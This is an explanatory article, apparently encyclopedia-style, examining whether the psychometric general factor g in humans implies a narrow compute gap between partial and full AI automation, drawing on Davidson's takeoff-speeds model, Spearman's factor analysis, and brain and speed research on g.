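# Human general intelligence (g) as an analogy for a threshold in machine intelligence

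## The argument from human g to a machine threshold

People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. For example, a person with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at picturing a rotated shape. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists summarise it with a single general factor, g, which they calculate from the correlations between tests. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a hint that machine abilities may also be linked. If they are, there may be a threshold of general ability around which an AI system becomes competent at most intellectual work within a short span of further progress.

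The argument combines AI research with research on human intelligence, two fields that have had little contact. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) observes with some surprise that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without drawing on the research on human intelligence, even though psychologists already had a definition of the term. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from one field or the other, so a reader needs to know terms from both.

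### Tests, correlations and IQ

A cognitive test is a set of problems with right and wrong answers, given to everyone under the same conditions. One test might ask for the meanings of words, another for a string of digits in reverse order. Psychologists usually give several tests together, as a battery. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) states that almost all the major tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have moved toward the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and associative memory.

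A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, a statistician converts each person's score on each test to its distance from that test's average, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The statistician then multiplies each person's two numbers together and averages the products over everybody. At a correlation of 1, everybody is exactly as many standard deviations above or below the average on one test as on the other. At 0, a high score on one test is no reason to expect a high or a low score on the other. Below 0, people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

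The maths and verbal sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. The blogger Scott Alexander has used that figure to argue about AI, according to *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong. The correlation is high but leaves plenty of room for exceptions. If a student scores one standard deviation above average in maths, beating 84% of the others, the best guess for her verbal score is 0.72 of a standard deviation above average, enough to beat about 76%. Many students like her will score well above or below that guess.

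An intelligence quotient, or IQ, turns a person's overall performance on a battery of tests into a position within a population. Test publishers scale the scores to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84% of people, and someone with 130 better than about 98%. IQ points show rank and don't measure an amount the way kilograms measure mass, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with 70.

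An AI benchmark is the nearest thing to a cognitive test for machines. It is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, and developers usually report the percentage their model gets right. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, HumanEval of short programs to write, and GPQA of hard science questions. Krakauer takes the parallel literally, treating a set of benchmarks as a test battery and each newly released model as a test-taker. But unlike a person's IQ, which depends on how other people perform, a model's percentage score does not depend on how other models do.

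### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous calculation over a large body of data. Forecasters measure the calculation's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A count of FLOP misses part of the progress in AI, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same arithmetic. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth of the arithmetic that those of 2020 needed, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. Because the totals are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

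Tom Davidson's forecast is the one the argument from g bears on most directly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. By a cognitive task he means any part of a job that the human brain does or that a worker could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's work includes some. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, and counts AI as able to do it only if organisations could profitably use AI for it within a year of making that a priority. In 2023 he thought AI could do less than 1% of cognitive tasks by this measure.

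Davidson's effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it could do 50%.

He explains the idea with a picture borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a landscape in which every place is a task, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and science and art high up. The water level is the capability of AI, and it rises as effective compute grows. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it. If most of the land is a plateau, a small rise covers nearly all of it, but if the land is mountainous, the water has to rise much further.

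Davidson's best guess is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much effective compute, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He calls the evidence weak. Progress in AI suggests a wide gap, since language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 4 orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do. But a gap much above 5 orders of magnitude seems to him hard to reconcile with how IQ rises with brain size in people, and with how much more capable people are than chimpanzees, whose brains are only a few times smaller.

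### Why the width matters

A narrow gap means little time between partial and full automation. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which assumes AI does not help with research, the effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about 8 years to cross. A gap of two takes only 2 or 3 years, because developers can cover roughly the first order of magnitude quickly by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips, which leaves only about one more to cover.

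AI that helps to improve AI shortens the wait. Davidson's fuller economic model, which includes this effect, gives about 5 years on his best-guess inputs. He also ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs, and the median was about 3 years. Of the runs that reached full automation this century, a tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The forecast doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though every point is only a little higher than its neighbour.

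The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's work, gives reasons why the speed of the transition matters. In a fast transition, people have less time to respond to early signs of danger, and safety researchers have less time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. There is also less time for the technology to spread, which raises the chance that whoever develops it first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

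The width of the gap also affects when full automation arrives. If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a narrower gap makes full automation arrive later and more abruptly, because AI that can do a fifth of the work comes later and has less time to speed up research.

### The five premises

The argument from g is an argument for a narrow gap. It runs as follows:

1. People who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others.
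2. This is because people have more or less of one capacity.
3. What varies between people is also what lets a mind do many kinds of task, so a mind that gains more of it improves across tasks.
4. Machine competence depends on a similar capacity.
5. Most tasks become feasible within a narrow range of that capacity, and added compute crosses the range quickly.

If all five hold, AI competence spreads across tasks together, and the effective FLOP gap is narrow.

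Premise 1 describes a pattern in test scores that psychologists call the positive manifold. Premise 2 is the common-cause account of that pattern, in which scores in vocabulary and arithmetic go together because both depend on one underlying capacity. Someone can accept the pattern and reject the explanation. Krakauer calls the statistic "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g".

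Premise 3 claims that whatever makes one person do better than another on most tests is also what allows people to take up engineering, law and chess at all. On this view, a mind that gained more of it would get better at nearly everything. The premise moves the argument from differences between people to the workings of a single mind. Correlations between test scores describe how people differ in ability, but the breadth of one mind, meaning how many kinds of task it can do, would exist even if everyone were equally able.

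Premise 4 extends the claim to machines. It can be true even if an AI model doesn't work like a brain, as long as something in the model, or something that goes into training it, plays the same part. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that this could be the raw amount of computation. Some forecasters already place machines on a human scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses, with very large uncertainty, that once models match top professionals, each further order of magnitude of effective compute raises them by a little over one standard deviation within a profession, along with some gain in speed and in the number of copies.

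Of the five premises, only premise 5 implies that a machine would gain its abilities quickly. A task's difficulty here means the level of ability at which a system becomes able to do it. If all of a machine's skills depended on one capacity, but task difficulties were spread evenly over 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, each addition to that capacity would improve every skill, yet the machine would become able to do the tasks one after another over a long stretch of progress. A threshold requires most of the difficulties to lie close together.

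### Who argues this

The five premises are a reconstruction. Davidson does not argue from g by name. In one argument, he extrapolates from the finding that people with larger brains have, on average, slightly higher IQs to a gap of about 2 orders of magnitude. In Alexander's version of the reasoning, people of low intelligence can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and the difference in computing power between their brains and those of very intelligent people is less than a factor of ten. A reviewer of Davidson's work, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, describes the picture behind it as a continuum of increasingly demanding work, each step with a higher minimum IQ, but thinks it can give only a loose lower bound on the gap.

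The extrapolation applies to machines only if IQ tracks ability at most paid work, if more of whatever raises IQ would make a mind more broadly capable, and if machines improve along the same scale as humans. These assumptions are close to premises 3 and 4, and premise 5 is that the scale is short.

Alexander comes closer to the argument from g itself. According to *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, he argues from correlations, such as the one between SAT sections, that intelligence in both people and machine learning is better thought of as one quite general faculty than as a set of narrow skills. This covers the steps from premise 1 to premise 4, but not premise 5, which comes from Davidson.

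### The weaker version

Davidson has another argument for a narrow gap, which doesn't depend on a single capacity. Jobs break down into subtasks, and different jobs share many of them. Giving a presentation, for example, involves finding articles, extracting what matters, planning, writing and checking for errors, and so does a good deal of other office work. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a toy model with 100 basic tasks, in which every larger task requires 90 of them. Because it is awkward to fit AI into half of a workflow, nobody can use AI on a larger task until it can do 80 of the 90. AI masters the basic tasks one at a time, in random order. Partial automation of the larger tasks begins only when AI has mastered nearly all of the 100, and full automation follows shortly after, for all of them at about the same time.

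This suggests a weaker version of the argument, which drops premise 2 and requires only that abilities grow together. They might do so because they all depend on one capacity, or because developers improve dozens of capacities at once whenever they add compute. The commenter who proposed computation as the machine equivalent of g argues similarly that arguments for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, still work if intelligence is a bundle of capacities and are only slightly weaker.

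The weaker version does require that the tasks people pay for have a lot of mental work in common. The wiki entry *General intelligence* gives an example of each extreme. A system that can drive blue cars is a tiny step from driving red ones, because the work is almost identical. Go turned out to be different, because programmers built a machine that beats every human player and can do nothing else. If most paid tasks are related the way driving blue cars and driving red cars are, the conclusion can hold even if no single capacity lies behind g.

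## The positive manifold and how g is calculated

Premise 1 is the least disputed step in the argument. Psychologists have found positive correlations between mental tests for more than a century, and even severe critics of g accept them. Critics dispute how much g adds to the correlations it is derived from, and that depends on how psychologists calculate it.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Charles Spearman published his evidence in a 1904 paper called *General Intelligence*. He tested 123 people: 60 children at a Berkshire village school within 100 yards of his house, 37 boys at a preparatory school that trained its pupils mainly for Harrow, and 26 adults.

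Spearman wanted to know whether clever children also have sharper senses. A child might listen to two tones and say which was higher, or pick the darker of two grey cards or the heavier of two identical-looking weights. The score was the smallest difference the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To measure intelligence, he used examination results and teachers' opinions of who was bright. In the village he also asked the oldest child to rank the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school", then questioned the second oldest separately as a check.

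Some of this went badly. Spearman arranged the light and weight tests at the preparatory school at a few hours' notice, the masters left the room, and some of the boys plainly didn't care. The pitch test there went much better, and he combined its results with the boys' examination marks and a ranking of their musical ability:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
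| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. "English" here covers everything the school taught in English, including history and scripture. The link between pitch and school work, which Spearman considered his main result, comes from only the 22 boys who took music lessons. Even with so few boys, a correlation of 0.66 is very unlikely to be a fluke, but the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 0.8.

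Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are, and Spearman had worked out a correction for this. In the village school, sensory and intelligence measures correlated at 0.38 on average, sensory measures with one another at 0.25, and intelligence measures with one another at 0.55. He divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.25 × 0.55 and got 1.01. From this and similar results he concluded that what the senses have in common is also what school work and common sense have in common, a single "Intellective Function".

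A true correlation can't be above 1, so the 1.01 shows how rough the inputs were. If the sensory measures had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the result would have been 0.87. The finding of positive correlations has held up much better than the claim of perfect unity.

### The one-factor model

Spearman also noticed that the columns of his table had nearly the same order. Classics correlated best with almost everything, then French, then English, and so on down to music. One common factor would produce this pattern if some subjects depended on it more than others. In modern terms the model is:

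score on test j = (loading of test j × g) + a part specific to test j

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading is the test's correlation with g. The specific part covers luck on the day and any skill that only this test requires. The model assumes that this part is unrelated to g and to the specific parts of the other tests.

The correlation between two tests is the average product of people's scores on them. Multiplying the formulas for the two scores gives four terms. Three of them include a specific part and average to zero. The fourth is the two loadings times g squared, and g squared averages 1. So under this model, the correlation is the product of the two loadings.

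Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for reading, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotating shapes. The correlations must then be:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.72 | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Rotation | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 for the three splits. All three products equal 0.3024 because each multiplies the same four loadings. Spearman's followers called these comparisons tetrads. If the products differ by more than sampling error allows, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

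In practice, researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations, not the other way around. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with reading and arithmetic, then dividing by the correlation between reading and arithmetic, gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. This is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.9, and finding it doesn't require observing g. With real scores, different sets of tests give slightly different answers, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that most closely reproduce all the correlations at once.

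The correlations among Spearman's four school subjects come fairly close to the pattern. Their three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, and with so few boys, these differences are no reason to reject a single factor.

If the model fits perfectly, g accounts for all the correlation between the tests. The blogger dynomight illustrates this in *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021) with a man called Bob. If you already know Bob's g, learning that he did well at paragraph comprehension should not change your guess about his coding speed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this strict version of the theory failed because researchers with larger and more varied sets of tests found correlations that g did not account for and that were too large to be chance.

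### Two ways of counting g's share

Studies often report the share of variation in test scores that g accounts for. For any one test, this share is the square of the test's correlation with g. The same rule applies to a correlation between two tests. French and English correlate at 0.67 in Spearman's table, so the boys' English marks account for 45% of the variation in their French marks, not 67%.

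In the worked example, g accounts for 81% of the variation in vocabulary, 64% in reading, 49% in arithmetic and 36% in rotation, an average of 57.5%.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which gives a higher share of variance from the same data. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. It includes no theory of where the scores came from, and Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, calls it "purely an algebraic undertaking". In the worked example, the first component accounts for about 67% of the variance, nearly ten percentage points more than the factor.

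The extra variance comes from the specific parts of the tests. A component is a sum of the actual scores, so it includes whatever is specific to the rotation test, which raises that test's correlation with the component. The component correlates at 0.89 with vocabulary, 0.85 with reading, 0.80 with arithmetic and 0.73 with rotation, while the true loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Rotation has the lowest true loading and gains the most. If four tests had nothing in common, the first component would still account for a quarter of the variance, and a common factor would account for none.

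The gap also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the factor's share is 40% however many tests there are, but the component's share is 55% with four tests and 45% with eleven. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of a large British health database, reports shares of 55% for the component and 40% for the factor on the same four tests.

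So it matters whether a study reports the share for the first component or for the g factor, and studies aren't consistent. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, cites a survey of research from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first component as g. The usual figure for g's share is 40 to 60%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives that range for the g factor, whereas Krakauer gives it for the first component. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi puts the typical share nearer a third. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the difference between the two methods. Krakauer's figures for AI models are component shares, so they should be compared with component shares for people.

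The choice of method has much less effect on how people rank. Major describes a 1991 comparison by Ree and Earles in which people's g scores from different methods correlated at 0.93 to 0.999, although he criticises how they built some of their factors.

### Group factors and the hierarchy

Spearman had already found an exception to his single factor. He compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. After his correction, what the Latin pair shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the French pair shared. Squaring that correlation gives 74% of the variance in common, which leaves 26% specific to each pair. Spearman thought activities shared something beyond the single factor only when they closely resembled each other.

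Many tests turned out to share abilities besides g. Suppose that vocabulary and reading in the worked example correlate at 0.80 instead of 0.72 because both depend on word knowledge. The first tetrad product rises to 0.336, while the other two stay at 0.3024. If the loadings on g are right, g can't account for the additional 0.08 in the correlation, and the model must include a group factor for verbal ability that arithmetic and rotation don't share.

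According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone at first rejected g and proposed seven group factors instead. But people's scores on the group factors also correlated with each other, so researchers could apply the same calculation to the factors and get g at a higher level. Thurstone eventually accepted this.

John Carroll produced the best-known version of the hierarchy in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 datasets. His three-stratum theory has g at the top, eight broad abilities below it and, by the count in *Giftedness*, over 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had a similar list of broad abilities but refused to put a general factor above them. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory combines their work with Carroll's, despite this disagreement about g. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability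 Theory at 30 Years* traces the merger to consultations between Carroll, Horn and the people who wrote the Woodcock–Johnson tests, who wanted a theory that test-makers could use.

The list of abilities is still changing. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities:

- comprehension and knowledge
- fluid reasoning, meaning reasoning about unfamiliar problems
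- working memory
- learning efficiency
- fluency in retrieving what one has learned
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

Learning and retrieval used to be one entry, until researchers found evidence that they were distinct. *Giftedness* describes an updated version with 16.

Researchers also disagree about where g belongs in the diagram. In a higher-order model, g affects a vocabulary score only through verbal ability, while in a bifactor model, g and verbal ability each affect the score directly. Both models have a general factor and group factors. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fits better in more than 90% of comparisons. It would be expected to fit somewhat better because it has more loadings that can be adjusted to suit the data.

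For premise 1, the hierarchy means that the tendency is strongest between similar tasks.

### How well the finding replicates

*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes the positive manifold as one of the best-established and most replicated findings in psychology. Most of the early evidence came from Europe and North America, so Western schooling could have been the cause.

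Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, used factor analysis on existing test data from 97 samples in 31 non-Western countries, covering 52,340 people. They found a single factor in 71 samples. Another 23 had several correlated factors, which produced a single factor when analyzed in turn. Only three samples did not show a clear general factor by either route. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, well inside the range quoted for Western samples.

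Some of the data came from researchers who were sceptical of g, which makes it harder to explain the result by selective collection. In notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), Warne stresses that the study can't rank countries, because comparing averages would require proof that each test works the same way in every culture. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a smaller study in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

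In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether different batteries produce the same g. A battery of mostly vocabulary tests and a battery of mostly puzzles, for example, might produce general factors that have little to do with each other. The researchers calculated g separately from three batteries that the same people had completed, and the three factors were almost perfectly correlated.

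Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. This was a harder test of the idea because the seamen were similar in age and had a narrower range of abilities than the general population, and because many of the tests measured perception and dexterity and few were verbal. The g factors from four of the batteries all correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher. The g factor from the fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar puzzles about completing patterns, had correlations with the others as low as 0.77.

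These are correlations between factors, which exclude what is specific to each test, so people's actual totals on two batteries would agree less closely. The Cattell result suggests that the agreement also depends on having enough variety in the tests. Major observes that the batteries with near-perfect agreement had 11 or more tests. He concludes from his own analysis that small batteries estimate g too poorly for theoretical research, particularly with principal components.

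The correlations are strongest among people who haven't trained for particular tests, which is another limit that matters for premise 1. Spearman attributed the somewhat smaller correlations between subjects in a Columbia University study to students choosing their courses and dividing their effort accordingly. Working adults specialise far more than students do. A good lawyer would probably have made a better than average engineer, but she can't design a bridge. The positive manifold is good evidence about how easily people do unfamiliar tasks and how well they do at common schooling, but weaker evidence about the skills they are paid for.

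### What positive correlations guarantee

Shalizi's main objection in *g, a Statistical Myth* is that if every correlation in a table is positive, the first component must mathematically have positive weights on every test. Finding such a component therefore adds no information beyond the positive manifold.

The first component is the weighted sum of test scores with the largest variance, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Its variance is 1 plus, for each pair of tests, twice the product of their two weights and their correlation. Because the correlations are all positive, any pair whose weights have opposite signs subtracts from the total. Making all the weights positive would turn those subtractions into additions and raise the variance, so the first component can't have both positive and negative weights.

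Finding that a factor explains a large share of the variance isn't much more informative. Shalizi randomly generated tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests and fitted a single factor to each. Across a thousand tables, the factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, and for 29% when no correlation was higher than 0.5. He also analysed ten features of different car models. The leading factor correlated positively with price, weight, length, horsepower and nearly everything else except fuel economy. It was a fair summary of a car's size, but nobody thinks a hidden size variable determines the car's engine and wheelbase.

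The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes the related point in Cato Unbound (2007) that all-positive correlations can require any number of dimensions. For example, two verbal tests might correlate at 0.8, two spatial tests might also correlate at 0.8, and each verbal test might correlate with each spatial test at 0.3. All six correlations are positive, and the first component weights the four tests equally and accounts for 60% of the variance, which is at the top of the usual range for g. But the tetrad products are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.09, so a single factor doesn't fit.

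The same example shows that positive correlations alone don't guarantee two of the findings already described, so a defender of g can reply that these findings go beyond the positive manifold. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post answering Shalizi, accuses him of leaving out the best evidence for g.

One is how well the models fit. A single factor fits the made-up case badly but usually comes close to fitting real tests. In the UK Biobank data, a single factor missed the researchers' preset standards on two of four measures of fit, and met all four once they allowed an extra correlation of 0.17 between two of the reasoning tests. dynomight removed g from the results of 12,813 members of the American armed forces on seven tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were small, though not zero. These findings support a hierarchy with a strong general factor and some group factors,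 but not Spearman's original model, and Turkheimer is right that the tests are not strictly one-dimensional. The evidence here is the fit of the whole hierarchy, since the algebra also guarantees a top factor whenever the factors below it all correlate positively.

Agreement between batteries is the more impressive finding. In the made-up case, the general factor from the verbal tests alone would correlate at just 0.375 with the general factor from the spatial tests alone. The Dutch seamen's correlations of 0.95 and above could easily have been lower.

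Shalizi responds to this too, arguing that test-makers validate new tests by checking that they correlate with old ones, so the batteries agree partly by design. That must explain some of the agreement, but it can't explain all of the positive manifold, because Spearman found it in Latin marks and pitch discrimination before IQ tests existed. Shalizi's more serious challenge is to premise 2. He shows that thousands of unrelated abilities can produce scores that a single factor fits very well, so even a perfect fit would not show that people have more or less of one capacity.

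## The case that g is one capacity

A good statistical fit can't settle premise 2, so its supporters need separate evidence of the capacity. Krakauer lists three proposals for what this capacity is: Spearman's "mental energy", the speed or efficiency of neural processing, which the American psychologist Arthur Jensen favoured, and a network joining the parietal and frontal lobes of the brain. Many psychologists would add working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

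Supporters argue that the simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that every mental task uses some common resource, and people differ in how much of it they have. A common resource would explain why different test batteries produce nearly the same g. *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, 2017) takes that agreement as a sign that a single process may affect all kinds of ability tests. The resource would presumably have a physical basis, so genes and brain regions that matter for one test should matter for the others. The tests that depend most on the resource should also best predict how people do at school and at work.

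### Mental energy and processing speed

Spearman's mental energy was a metaphor for the overall efficiency of the brain, as *High-performing teams* explains. Nobody can measure it except through test scores, so no correlation between it and g could be evidence for or against it.

Jensen's proposal is easier to test. *Binet's Error* describes the logic behind it. Researchers give people tasks easy enough for everyone to get right, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, so that people differ only in how quickly they respond. People are compared to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. A person with a faster processor would complete every mental step sooner, which would improve all of their abilities.

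*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of mental speed with a total of 53,542 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and speed on a single task was −0.24, according to *Processing speed, working memory, and executive functions* (Frischkorn, Schubert and Hagemann, 2019). The correlation is negative because more intelligent people tend to take less time, and it accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence. When researchers pool reaction times from several tasks, the correlation strengthens to between −0.40 and −0.50, which accounts for 16 to 25% of the variation.

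Schubert and her colleagues found a much stronger link by timing the brain's responses. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 122 adults during three sets of simple tasks, such as deciding whether two letters were the same. Each stimulus produces a series of peaks in the recording, with the early peaks reflecting perception and the later ones reflecting evaluation and memory. The researchers repeated the recordings months later to separate people's lasting speed from day-to-day variation. Lasting speed in the later stages of processing accounted for about 80% of the variance in g, a correlation of about 0.9.

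This is the best single result for the speed account, but it supports a much narrower claim than that intelligent people have faster brains in general. If they did, they should have been faster at every stage, but their advantage was in the later stages. Schubert and colleagues conclude that it comes from passing information efficiently from attention and working memory to memory storage. The 80% figure comes from a statistical model of only 122 people, so the true figure could be much lower.

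### Working memory

Repeating a list of digits backwards takes more mental work than repeating it forwards, and it has almost twice the loading on intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites this as early evidence linking working memory to intelligence. Its title is a reply to an influential 1990 paper, which concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working memory. The 1990 paper used 15 reasoning tests and six working-memory tasks in four groups of people, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the reasoning and working-memory factors.

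Some of that agreement came from the choice of tests. On one reasoning test, people had to work out the average length of someone's working day, and on one working-memory test they had to divide 8 by 4, so those who were good at arithmetic had an advantage on both.

Later estimates vary. One meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence (23% of the variance). Other researchers reanalysed its data using a factor for each ability, which removes much of the measurement error, and found 0.85 (72%). A separate meta-analysis of 14 datasets also used factors and found 0.72 (52%). The two higher figures are the fairer comparison, though the 0.72 is a correlation with fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities under g, rather than with g itself.

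A correlation of 0.85 would make working memory a strong candidate for the one capacity behind g if working memory also caused the differences in intelligence. Training studies can test this, because improving people's working memory should then improve their reasoning. One early experiment found better reasoning after 8 to 19 days of practice at about 25 minutes a day, but two better-controlled experiments did not. A meta-analysis of 87 training studies found a large improvement on the trained tasks (0.8 of a standard deviation), a smaller one on other working-memory tasks (0.3), and less than 0.1 on verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

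Supporters can reply that ten hours of practice may teach tricks for one task without enlarging the underlying capacity, and Hagemann and colleagues agree that so little training could hardly change a stable trait. So they tried interfering with working memory instead. They gave 60 people Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning about visual patterns, while each person also did a second task. Scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention. This interference explained 15% of the variance in reasoning scores and 40% of the variance in scores on working-memory tests. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects reasoning but that other things must matter too. The 15% depends on how demanding the second task was, so it isn't an estimate of how much working memory contributes to differences between people.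 The gap between 15% and 40% is more informative because it shows that the interference affected reasoning less than working memory.

Speed and working memory, the two best candidates, must overlap as explanations, because if each accounts for up to 80% of the variance, their separate contributions would add up to more than all of it. Frischkorn and colleagues tested the plausible idea that control of attention links the two, but their results didn't support it. They gave 101 people tasks that required them to switch rules, update what they were remembering or ignore distractions. The extra time that these demands added for each person had no consistent relation to speed, working memory or intelligence, whereas the person's general quickness across all the conditions was consistently related to them.

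### The parieto-frontal network and brain damage

Jung and Haier (2007), in *The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT) of intelligence*, reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and repeatedly found much the same regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, with some in the temporal and occipital lobes. In this theory, the parietal lobe turns what people see and hear into abstractions and works with the frontal lobe to test possible solutions. The anterior cingulate then helps select one response and suppress the others. Someone in whom these regions communicate efficiently would do better at almost any difficult task.

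Jung and Haier's theory names a set of brain regions and connections, not a single quantity that researchers can measure in each person, so it has no single correlation with g. Overall brain size is only a weak guide to IQ. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (2026) found, in several large groups of people, that g correlates with measures of the brain's overall wiring, such as the average strength of its connections and how easily information could travel across it. This fits the idea of integration but doesn't single out the parietal and frontal lobes.

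Studies of brain damage can show which regions a task requires, whereas imaging shows only which regions are active during the task or differ between people. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave Raven's matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, particularly when the damage was on the right, but patients with damage elsewhere, including the parietal lobe, did as well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance on the test depends on every part of a widely distributed network.

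In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) calculated g from a battery of 23 tests in 473 patients. They instead linked low g mostly to damage in the left hemisphere, around where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Low g was also associated with widespread disconnections between left-hemisphere regions, which fits Jung and Haier's account better.

The two results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Raven's matrices are a single visual test, while the larger battery was about half verbal. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded patients with serious language problems, who would mostly have had left-hemisphere damage. Even so, two large studies placed g on opposite sides of the brain, which is awkward for the view that g is one mechanism.

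Critics of the common-cause account often point out that brain damage can remove one ability and spare the rest. Sozer and colleagues describe a patient with a right-hemisphere injury who had low visuospatial ability but average g. A second patient, with left-hemisphere damage, also did badly on visuospatial tests, but in the model these low scores were due to low g, and the specifically visuospatial part of the ability was intact.

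Defenders of g can fairly reply that they expect patients of both kinds. In a hierarchical model, a visuospatial score depends on g and on a narrower spatial ability, and an injury can affect either. The first patient rules out only a theory in which g is the whole of intelligence, and even Spearman held that every test score also depends on a factor specific to that test.

The second patient's case is weaker evidence for g than it looks. The model separates g from the specific abilities by definition, so somebody who does badly on many kinds of test must come out with low g. An injury could lower scores on many kinds of test by damaging one general mechanism, or by severing a bundle of nerve fibres that serves several separate mechanisms.

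### Twins and generalist genes

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. To test whether the same genes affect two abilities, researchers compare one twin's verbal score with the other twin's puzzle score. If these scores correlate more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both abilities. Researchers use this comparison to estimate a genetic correlation, which measures how strongly the genetic effects on one ability correlate with those on the other.

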